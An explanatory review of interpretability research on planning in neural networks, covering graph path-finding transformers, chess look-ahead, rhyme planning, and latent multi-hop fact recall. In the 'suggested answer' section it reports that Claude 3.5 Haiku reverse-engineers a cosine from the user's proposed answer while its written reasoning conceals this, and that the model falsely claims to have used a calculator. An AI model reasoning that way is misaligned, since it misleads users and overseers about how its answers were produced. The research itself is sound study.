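Path merging seems best described as a goal-directed choice made after a search that isn't goal-directed. The network's answer depends on the goal as much as the tree network's does, and a person who worked out every route through a city and then looked up the one to the station would also be planning in the ordinary sense. But the goal-change test requires both the intermediate computation and the next step to change, and the merging stays the same whatever the goal is. This matters to anyone trying to read a model's aims from its activations, because the records would contain routes to many places and wouldn't show which one was the goal.

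The trained networks may not fit this description completely. Without a causal mask, every position can attend to the goal from layer 1, so the merges could depend on it. Changing only the goal and comparing the records, especially those on irrelevant branches, would show whether they do. In a model with a causal mask, records at edge positions before the goal can't depend on it, as with the tree network's registers.

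### Choosing the nearest edge

A record of reachable nodes shows whether a child leads to the goal, but not how far away the goal is. Stored distances provide both pieces of information. *MINAR* (2026) found an example in a graph neural network, which passes messages along a graph's edges. The network learned to compute shortest distances and to determine whether one node could be reached from another. It got every reachability test right by multiplying its stored distance by a negative weight and comparing the result with a threshold, without a separate method for the task.

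Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, found evidence that a transformer can navigate by distance. They trained two-layer transformers to write the shortest path between two nodes in undirected graphs of up to 10 nodes that could contain cycles. Accuracy on unseen graphs reached 99.42%. Two layers couldn't do this by climbing one edge per layer, since some of the paths have nine edges.

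In their prompts, a marker token follows each edge. After the first layer, the vectors at these markers seem to form a rough map, with edges that are close together in the graph also close together on the map. Cohen and colleagues compared this map with one from spectral graph theory, which derives coordinates from the connections in a graph. They first built the line graph, which has a node for each edge of the original and connects two of these if the edges share an endpoint. They then took its normalised Laplacian,

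$$\bar{L} = D^{-1/2}(D - A)D^{-1/2}$$

where *A* shows which nodes of the line graph are connected and *D* how many connections each one has. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues give each edge a set of coordinates, and these tend to place well-connected edges near one another. Distances on the two maps agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.92 for the network with four attention heads.

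In the second layer, one head attends to the edges that touch the current node and another to the edges that touch the goal. Cohen and colleagues propose that the network then takes whichever edge at the current node is nearest to any edge at the goal. In the ten-node star graph from the first section, for example, the start is 0, the goal is 5, and the branches are 0–4–7–2, 0–9–1–5 and 0–3–8–6. Edges 0–4, 0–9 and 0–3 touch the start, and only 1–5 touches the goal. Edge 0–9 should be the nearest because it is on the same branch as 1–5, so the network would then move to 9.

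If the goal changes to 6, the map stays the same, because the goal comes after the edges in the prompt. The second head now attends to 8–6, the nearest edge at the start becomes 0–3, and the answer changes to 3. The network never has to find node 8 as an intermediate result. If the goal changes from 5 to 1, a backward chain would become one edge shorter, but this network would still make a single comparison, only with different edges.

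Cohen and colleagues' network also learned in the order one would expect if it compares distances in a single operation. It first learned paths of a single edge, perhaps with a simple lookup, and then improved on all longer paths at the same time. The tree network instead learned the steps nearest the goal first.

They also predicted that a network would need vectors with more than 45 numbers to represent the whole map, because a graph with 10 nodes can have up to 45 edges. Networks with 64 numbers per vector learned the task, and a network with 32 failed. The smaller network succeeded when the graphs had at most 15 or 25 edges, but failed when the limit was 35. This supports the idea that vector width limits the network more than depth does, although the same results would be expected if the network stored one item per edge in some other way.

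The rest of the evidence is weaker than that for the tree network. Cohen and colleagues inspected attention patterns and measured correlations, but they didn't replace any activations to see whether the answer changed. They compared the maps after averaging over 100 reshuffled versions of each graph, because the causal mask hides later edges from earlier ones. But the network has to answer from one version, in which its map must be less accurate. They also don't explain how a single layer computes the map.

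A separate program implementing the proposed method found the right path 99.32% of the time. One eigenvector was enough for about 80% of graphs. The program used more for the others, and the number was apparently chosen for each graph according to whether the program succeeded. A version with a fixed number would probably do worse, so the close match with the network's own accuracy is less impressive than it looks.

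### Looking ahead in chess

All of these networks learned artificial tasks designed for research. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine built to win games. It normally combines a neural network with a search program that explores many lines of play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program, so it chose each move in one forward pass. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and its rating on the chess site Lichess is above 2600.

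The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token and has no causal mask. It scores a move using only the final vectors at the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also represent future moves at the squares those moves involve.

In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White checkmates on the third move by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter when it chooses the knight move. They tested this on 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't, because simple rules of thumb are less likely to solve those.

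For activation patching, they made small changes to each board that altered the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker version. They then copied activations from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands cut the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from patching any other square averaged only 0.55, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, which naturally matter.

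One attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Jenner and colleagues set the attention weight connecting these two squares to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this cut the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads attend between squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. When the third move was a rook move, for example, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square. Blocking the matching heads in this way cut the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, so the network seems to compute what the piece would do from that square. A probe also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

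#### How far ahead

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles, though its size varied with the pattern of squares involved. The head in layer 12 sometimes carried information directly from the fifth move to the first. For the seventh move, patching had only a small effect, and the probe did only slightly better than on a random network. The evidence is therefore much firmer for looking five moves ahead (three by the player and two by the opponent) than for seven, although Cruz describes the network as looking up to seven moves ahead.

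Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, but Cruz also selected about 600 puzzles in which the network's output did not clearly favor one of two first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, which suggests that it weighs the two lines against each other. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated the attention and MLPs of a newer Leela network with simpler, interpretable components. They similarly found that the computations for different candidate moves ran largely in parallel.

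#### Why this isn't backward chaining

Jenner and colleagues say that the head in layer 12 moves information "backward in time", meaning from a later move to an earlier one. Any program that looks ahead must do this at some point. A forward search, for instance, follows a line to its end and then uses the result to judge the first move. A network that started from a checkmate and worked back to the current position could show the same transfer, and these experiments don't distinguish between the two. Cruz says it isn't even settled whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

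The goal-change test doesn't apply here either. Training builds the aim of winning into the network, so the input contains no goal to replace. Changing the board changes only the starting position.

The chess network also shows that whether an answer is correct is a poor guide to the computation that produced it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output was wrong. They repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

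The late layers seem to favour safe moves, while the puzzle solutions often involve sacrificing a piece. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. A network could fail the goal-change test in the same way, by computing the right step for the new goal and then overriding it.

### Telling the computations apart

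Researchers can distinguish these computations by changing something inside the network and checking for a particular predicted result. They have done this for the tree network and the chess network. For path merging and stored distances, the experiments in the last column of this table would be the most direct tests.

| Computation | What the network stores, and where | What changes with the goal | How range grows with layers | Experiment that would identify it |
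|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining | The node reached so far from the goal, at the last position | The intermediate nodes and the choice of next step | One edge per layer | Swap in an activation from another tree with the same intermediate node. The answer should survive. |
| Parallel reachability | The nodes that each node can reach, or that can reach it, at that node's position | The final lookup, if the records ignore the goal | Up to double per layer | Change the goal and compare the records. They should stay the same. |
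| Stored distances | Coordinates for each edge, at the marker after it | Which edges the network measures distance to | No clear link to depth; two layers handle all paths in graphs of up to 10 nodes | Move a wrong edge's vector closer to the goal's edges. The network should take that edge. |
| Forward look-ahead | Future moves, on the squares where they land | Can't be tested, because the input has no separate goal | Not measured; 15 layers give firm evidence up to the fifth move | Disrupt a future move's square, or cut its link to the first move. The first move should become less likely. |

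## Working backward from a planned word or a suggested answer

Researchers trained the tree and graph networks on a single task that rewarded planning. A production language model learns mostly from ordinary text, and its prompts seldom specify a goal the way a path-finding problem does. But some text must end in a particular way. The second line of a rhyming couplet must rhyme with the first, and a worked calculation must reach its answer. A model that selected the ending first and then chose earlier words to lead to it would be doing something like backward chaining.

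*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes two cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, works backward from a goal, which is sometimes called backward chaining. One case involves a couplet, and the other involves an arithmetic problem in which the user suggests an answer.

### Building an attribution graph

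Causal scrubbing needs a detailed hypothesis, and with a large model researchers often don't know what to look for. Single neurons don't help much either, since most of them respond to several unrelated things. Attribution graphs are a way to generate hypotheses. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on an 18-layer language model, and the same group then applied it to Haiku in these steps:

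1. The researchers train a transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate the model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. Only a few features are active at a time, and the researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.
2. They run the prompt and correct for the transcoder's mistakes. Wherever its output differs from the real model's, they add an error node that makes up the difference. They also copy the real model's attention patterns and hold them fixed.
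3. They pick an output token, such as "rabbit", and trace back which features raised or lowered its score, which features affected those, and so on to the input.
4. They prune the nodes and links that contributed little, and group features with related meanings by hand.
5. They test the result on the original model, by suppressing or activating a group of features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They chose the labels and groups before measuring these effects.

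Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a simpler transcoder that handles one MLP at a time:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *h* is the MLP's input, *z* is the list of feature activations, most of them zero, and *h̃′* is the predicted output. Training sets the *W*s and *b*s, and *f* is a fixed function. The transcoder for Haiku also lets a feature contribute directly to the MLP outputs of later layers.

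#### What the graph leaves out

The method's biggest gap is that it doesn't explain attention. It copies the model's attention patterns, so the graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model attended there. Lindsey and colleagues ran into this when studying how Haiku breaks off a harmful answer. Features that mark the start of a new sentence seemed to help it stop. When the researchers suppressed these features with attention held fixed, Haiku still refused, but in different words. When they let attention change too, it continued the harmful answer. The features acted mainly by changing attention, so the graph couldn't show their main effect.

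This gap matters a lot for backward chaining because the tree network's lookups happen in attention. An attribution graph would show each parent node arriving at the last position, but not the comparison that selected it. A production model could contain a similar circuit, and its attribution graph might show little of how the circuit works.

Error nodes are another gap, because nobody can interpret them. The intervention results also need careful interpretation, because the researchers held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer were bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

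*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The cases therefore show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is.

### A couplet that ends in "rabbit"

The prompt contains a request for a rhyming couplet and the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku, picking its most likely token each time, continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to improvise, writing most of the line freely and looking for a suitable rhyme only at the end.

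Important parts of the graph for "rabbit" were at the newline token, before the second line began. Features on "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for the rhyming sound, which in turn activated features for words that could end the second line, including "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features helped promote the word.

The newline seems to serve as working memory here, like the tree network's registers, but it stores candidates for the goal itself.

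To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the probability of the last word when they did it at the newline, but not at other positions.

They also made a graph for "like", a word in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the newline fed into features for comparisons, which promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the wording changed to suit "habit". *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of the resulting lines, "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison.

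In a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues activated "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems and let Haiku write the whole second line. Haiku ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. For example, it normally follows "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" activated it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In both cases the activated word overrode the rhyme with "light".

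The 70% figure measures how often researchers can impose an ending, not how often Haiku plans one. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words Haiku plans.

### Does this count as backward planning?

The case for calling this backward planning depends on three claims:

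- The model represents the final word before it starts the line.
- This representation is more than a prediction of the next token.
- It causes the model to choose earlier words that suit the ending.

Maar and colleagues distinguish forward planning, which is forming a representation of the goal in advance, from backward planning, which is using that representation to choose the words that come before the goal. Forward planning in this sense is unrelated to forward chaining. The first two claims concern forward planning, so both could be true of a model that doesn't plan backward.

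#### Is the ending represented early?

In Haiku, the evidence is fairly direct, at least for the poems where the features were found. Most open models seem to work differently. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the newline in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, these probes were clearly more accurate than probes at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the accuracy gap grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest, where 1 is perfect accuracy.

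But the newline's activations may encode the sound of the preceding word without the model using that information. Ma and Rui tested this by activation patching. For example, they took the newline's activations from a prompt whose first line ended in "fear" and put them into a run where it ended in "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions then rhymed with the word from the source prompt. This figure comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and its 95% confidence interval is 48% to 78%.

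In the other 13 models, patching the newline had almost no effect, even at every layer at once. Patching the last word of the first line worked in nearly all of them, so these models keep using the rhyme word itself. Probes had found rhyme information at the newline in some of these models, but those models don't seem to use it.

#### Is it more than a likely next token?

The word after the newline is "His", so "rabbit" isn't the model's prediction for the next token. An association with the carrots in the first line could explain why "rabbit" was active, but not why "habit" was active too. The two words rhyme, which fits the path in the graph from the rhyme features to the candidates.

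Models might also carry information about distant words in any kind of text. Ma and Rui tested this on passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text. Their probes got steadily worse with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did about as well as guessing from word frequency. In the couplets, the probes predicted the rhyming word far better than that, even though it came eight tokens after the newline on average.

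Hanna and Ameisen point out that accurately predicting a model's future tokens wouldn't show that it plans. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict many of the later tokens, though the task needs no plan. They therefore count an early representation as planning only if it causes the later word. The experiments with "green" meet this requirement for Haiku.

#### Does it shape the words in between?

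The hardest claim to establish is that the model works backward from the planned word. Activating "rabbit" might simply make related words more likely throughout the line. One of the altered lines describes stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit", and the model could have written "hop" and "bounce" because they go with rabbits, without choosing them to lead up to the ending.

The choice between "a" and "an" is a cleaner test because it depends on how the next word begins, not on its topic. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. They found that features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article and fed into features that promote "an".

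Suppressing the planning features made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had got wrong. The interventions had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because models write "a" by default. To test whether the planning features promoted "an" directly, the researchers froze the model's other features and repeated the experiment. The effects were much weaker, which suggests that the plan works mainly through intermediate features for choosing an article.

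This is convincing evidence of backward planning, but only one word ahead. Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" reliably, in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it, while models with 1.7 billion parameters or fewer always wrote "a". Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had some of the same features but often failed to activate them.

### Whole lines of verse in open models

Maar and colleagues tested longer stretches of text in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method, steering, doesn't need a transcoder. They took 85 first lines for each of ten rhymes and averaged the activations at one position, either the last word or the newline. The difference between the averages for two rhymes gives a vector that should move the model from one rhyme to the other:

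$$s_{1 \to 2} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1)$$

They added this vector at a single token, using the layer and position that worked best, and let the model write the second line. For each pair of rhymes, they generated 1,000 couplets, 50 for each of 20 new first lines. With steering, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct one without it. For example, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

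Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in a line lead toward its rhyme. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. For example, one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". In the test, the model saw only "And stood for years, enduring every". If it completes lines like this with an "-ick" word more often than it does lines written for other rhymes, the wording itself must lead toward the sound. Every model beat chance on this test. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own.

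The researchers also steered models at the end of questions, for example from "whale" toward "elephant". In all 23 models, this shifted the balance between "a" and "an" toward the article that fits the new answer. They conclude that implicit planning is universal and appears in models as small as 1 billion parameters.

That claim seems too strong for verse. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The model has already read the last word, which is a rhyme word, so shifting its activations from "-ing" toward "-ight" may just make the model treat the first line as if it had ended differently. An experimenter could also do this by editing the prompt. Steering at the last word shows that the required sound influences the second line from early on, but not that the model has chosen a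 word to end on, as Haiku seems to do with "rabbit".

#### A negative result

Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning when they studied how Qwen-3 models completed couplets from 985 first lines. The larger models write most of the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that detect the approaching line break cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected from the Haiku model.

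Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those for a different sound. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features influence the ending. But steering didn't lead the models to write lines that set up the new rhyme any better. When the researchers removed the last word of each line and had the steered model supply a new one, it produced the new rhyme equally often whether the rest of the line had been written with or without steering.

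This appears to contradict Maar and colleagues, who tested some of the same models, but the tests may differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model could rely only on the wording of the second line, and even a slight lean toward one sound could show up. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and steered strongly toward the new rhyme, which could easily hide a slight lean. They also say that their rule for finding rhyme features misses many of them. Together, the results suggest that the wording leans toward the rhyme in these models, but only weakly.

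Hanna and Ameisen found possible signs of planning over short phrases. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated similar features while models continued children's stories, larger models more often produced a phrase that led up to the word, but few outputs did so coherently.

#### How later words use the plan

In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced how the planned word influences the words leading up to it. They steered the model at the newline in layer 27 and examined positions in the second line where this changed its choice of words. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, accounted for most of the effect. In the four couplets they analysed, patching only these heads' steered activations into an unsteered run recovered 59% to 93% of the change in the model's preference.

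The two heads attend to the end of the first line from every position in the second line, but they affect word choice only at some positions, usually late in the line. So most of the early words don't seem to depend on the plan, even though it is available throughout. Later MLPs turn the information into predictions of particular words.

Ma and Rui found the attention heads in Gemma-3-27B that bring the rhyme to the newline. Five heads in layers 28 and 30 accounted for about 90% of the effect of patching the whole newline. The model can also get the rhyme from the last word. Maar and colleagues found that it still rhymed and planned well when they blocked attention to either the newline or the last word, and failed only when they blocked both.

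### Working back from a suggested answer

The arithmetic case matches the tree network more closely, because the goal is in the prompt. The problem is to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user says they got 4 by hand. Haiku can't calculate that cosine, at least not directly, but its chain of thought gives the value as 0.8, and 0.8 times 5 is 4.

The graph that Lindsey and colleagues made for the value 0.8 shows Haiku working backward from the user's suggested answer of 4. Features for 4 combine with features for 5 to activate a group of features that represents dividing 4 by 5, and this group promotes the digit 8. The 5 comes partly from the problem and partly from the phrase "Multiplying this by 5", which Haiku had already written. The written reasoning presents 0.8 as the cosine and does not mention the division.

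The number alone wouldn't reveal this. The cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, so 0.8 happens to be correct to one decimal place.

The researchers tested the graph by suppressing each group of features. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku's answer away from 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4 ÷ 5, or those that promote 8, also made an answer beginning with 8 less likely.

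They also changed the suggested answer, which is the goal-change test from the first section. Haiku's chain of thought consistently arrived at the new suggestion. When they did the same with a problem Haiku can solve, which requires the square root of 0.64, it sometimes second-guessed itself but always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and gave the correct answer. When they asked for the cosine without suggesting an answer, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it doesn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so that answer was probably a guess.

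Together, these results are the clearest evidence that a production model can work backward from a goal. Haiku's written steps change with the goal, and the suppression experiments show that the original value depended on dividing the suggested answer. It's also hard to explain 0.8 as a word merely associated with 4.

The evidence comes from one artificial problem, and Lindsey and colleagues had a clear idea beforehand of what they would find. The graph doesn't explain why Haiku attended to the user's suggestion, because it leaves out that part of the computation. Hanna and Ameisen couldn't look for the same behaviour in open models, because Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters struggle with tasks this complex.

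#### When nobody supplies the answer

A model can work backward from an answer only if it already has one. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models form an answer early in their written reasoning. The researchers trained probes on activations from different points in the chain of thought to predict what would come later, including the final answer, upcoming tokens and the length of the reasoning.

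On tasks that combine several steps, the probes could predict the final answer only near the end, after the model had done the relevant work. On other tasks, the probes found early hints of the answer, but these were less accurate than the model's answer when it skipped the chain of thought. Xu, Yu and colleagues think these hints reflect pattern matching rather than a precise plan. The probes' predictions of upcoming tokens also got worse quickly with distance, and they couldn't reliably predict how long the reasoning would be.

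The early hints were still useful for spotting easy questions. The researchers used them to skip the chain of thought on 16.2% of questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and 12.4% from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.03.

A probe can miss information that a model holds in some other form, so these results don't rule out long-range plans. But they fit the two Haiku cases, where the goal was easy to obtain. The user supplied the 4, and the first line of the couplet narrowed the ending to a few words. When a model has to work out the answer itself, it probably has no goal to reason backward from until most of the work is done.

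### One backward step in each pass

Each of these cases involves only one step backward from the goal:

| Case | Goal | Backward step within one pass | What happens in other passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couplet in Haiku | "rabbit", formed at the newline | From "rabbit" to a comparison, which gives "like" | Each pass reads the stored goal and chooses one more word |
| Article in Qwen-3 | "accountant", formed before the article | From "accountant" to "an" | The next pass can write "accountant" |
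| Suggested answer in Haiku | 4, given in the prompt | From 4 to 0.8, by undoing the multiplication | Later passes multiply 0.8 by 5 and arrive at 4 |

The graphs also contain links that serve other purposes. In the couplet, the path from the sound of "it" to "rabbit" forms the goal, and the path from the comparison features to "like" turns the choice of a comparison into a word. Only the link from "rabbit" to a comparison goes from the goal to something that should come before it.

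Backward chaining would repeat that step, as the tree network did up to five times in one pass. None of these studies shows a language model using the result of one backward step to take another. A slightly harder version of the cosine problem could test for this. Suppose the user wants the cosine multiplied by 5 and then increased by 2, and suggests the answer 6. To write 0.8 for the cosine, the model would have to work back from 6 to 4 and then from 4 to 0.8. If it did both in one pass, the 4 should appear as an intermediate result in the graph, and replacing it with a 3 should change the cosine the model writes to 0.6.

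The goal of ending a line of verse with "rabbit" can influence several words in the line. Each of those words comes from a separate forward pass that starts from the same stored goal, and the passes don't build a chain of subgoals leading back from "rabbit" to the start of the line.

Unless the model writes the goal down, forming the goal and reasoning back from it can't together use more layers than a single pass has. This is because later passes can use a stored goal only in the layers after the one where it was stored. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme reaches the newline at about layer 30 of 62, so only the layers after that can use it to choose a word.

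## Chaining remembered facts without writing the middle step

No language model in the previous section used the result of one backward step to take another. But language models do sometimes take two dependent steps in one pass when they answer questions about facts. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can first identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall the name of his mother, Lula. If it does this without writing his name, researchers call it latent multi-hop reasoning. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the unstated item that links the two hops. If $e_1$ is the song, $r_1$ maps a song to its singer and $r_2$ maps a person to their mother, then the bridge is $e_2 = r_1(e_1)$ and the answer is

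$$e_3 = r_2(r_1(e_1))$$

This is forward chaining, and it involves no planning, because the model has no routes to choose between and no goal to work back from. The second lookup can't begin until the first has finished, and the same is true of two steps of backward chaining. Fact chains therefore help show how many serial steps a language model can fit into one forward pass.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

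The best-known example comes from the attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues made for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin".

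To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". When they put in features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". The second hop therefore finds the capital of whatever place the bridge features represent, even though the prompt still mentions Dallas.

The graph also has a direct link from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas. Haiku could have learned this link from texts that mention both cities. Swapping the state changed the answer, which would not have happened if the direct link alone had determined it, so the two-hop route matters more on this prompt. In ordinary use, both routes give the same answer.

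### The bridge in early layers, the answer in later ones

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two hops across many kinds of facts. They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, a public database, and tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To measure how strongly a model recalls the bridge, they took the residual stream at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into next-token probabilities, as if the layer were the last one:

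$$\text{EntRec}^{\ell}(e_2) = \log \operatorname{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U\big)_{e_2}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the vector after layer ℓ, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns vectors into token scores, and the subscript selects the first token of "Stevie Wonder".

For the first hop, they compared this score with the score when the prompt mentioned "the singer of 'Thriller'" instead. In the 7-billion-parameter model, naming the right song raised the recall of Stevie Wonder, or the equivalent bridge, in up to 71% of prompts, compared with 50% by chance. The percentage was higher in larger models. For the second hop, they altered the activations to strengthen the recall of the bridge and checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in about 60% of cases, with little change across model sizes.

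Both tests succeeded together about 40% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Results varied widely by type of question, and for up to 23% of types, the two hops worked together in more than 80% of prompts.

These results are modest and measure small shifts in probability, not correct answers. The recall score may also miss a lot, because it only detects a bridge that the model is close to outputting. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) applied a similar measure to 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B can recall. The right entity was among the ten most likely tokens 78% of the time at the point where the model outputs the fact, but at most 0.1% of the time in layers 8 to 26 when the same entity served as a bridge.

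*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used Patchscopes, a method that can read other forms of the bridge. It copies an activation into a second prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and the model continues the list. If the model starts to describe John Lennon, the activation must have carried some representation of him.

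They collected 82,020 two-hop queries, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and studied six models. For each model, they compared queries it answered correctly with queries it got wrong even though it recalled both facts correctly when asked for each separately. The table gives the average layer at which Patchscopes first detected the bridge (John Lennon) at the last token of "Imagine", and the answer (Yoko Ono) at the last token of the query.

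| Model | Total layers | Bridge, when the model is right | Bridge, when it is wrong | Answer, when it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

This is the origin of the standard picture, in which early layers identify the bridge entity at the end of the phrase that describes it. Attention in the middle layers then carries it to the last position, where later layers look up the second fact.

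This also explains why a model can know both facts and still fail. A transformer stores facts in particular layers, and each pass goes through each layer only once. If the model identifies Lennon at layer 20 but stores the name of his wife in layer 15, it can no longer look her up in that pass. Written reasoning avoids this problem because the name "John Lennon" enters the next pass at the first layer.

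To test this, Biran and colleagues used a method they call back-patching. They copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and let the pass continue from there. In up to 66% of the queries a model had got wrong, at least one such patch produced the right answer. This suggests that the model often had the information it needed, but too late in the pass to use it. The 66% is an upper limit on what back-patching could achieve for someone who didn't already know the answer, because it counts a query as fixed if any pair of layers worked.

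The layer averages are weaker support for the idea that the bridge appears too late when models are wrong. It appeared clearly later in three of the six models, at about the same layer in one, and slightly earlier in the other two. Patchscopes also found the bridge in only 41% to 78% of cases, and the averages leave out the rest.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

If the hops run in layer order, the bridge should become readable before the answer that depends on it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions of up to four hops. It applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using only questions that the model answered correctly and whose facts it also got right separately.

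On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at Llama 3's last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became readable at the end of the subject's name, at layer 5.6. Among individual questions where both were readable, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop cases. Liu and colleagues write that two-hop questions show no inversion. That is true of the averages, with the bridge readable at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1, but not of the 37% of two-hop cases where the answer came first.

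One proposal is that early layers recall many things suggested by the words of the question, sometimes including the final answer, and attention in later layers picks out the relevant one. On this view, models don't work through the hops in strict order, and back-patching helps by strengthening the early recall of the answer rather than by giving the model more time.

The inversion is less clear than the main result suggests. In GPT-J, the answer to four-hop questions appeared on average about four layers after the first bridge, as the standard account predicts. Patchscopes also produces noisy text from early layers, and this text may name a common country or city by coincidence. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question, the gap in Llama 3 shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on how they applied the filter.

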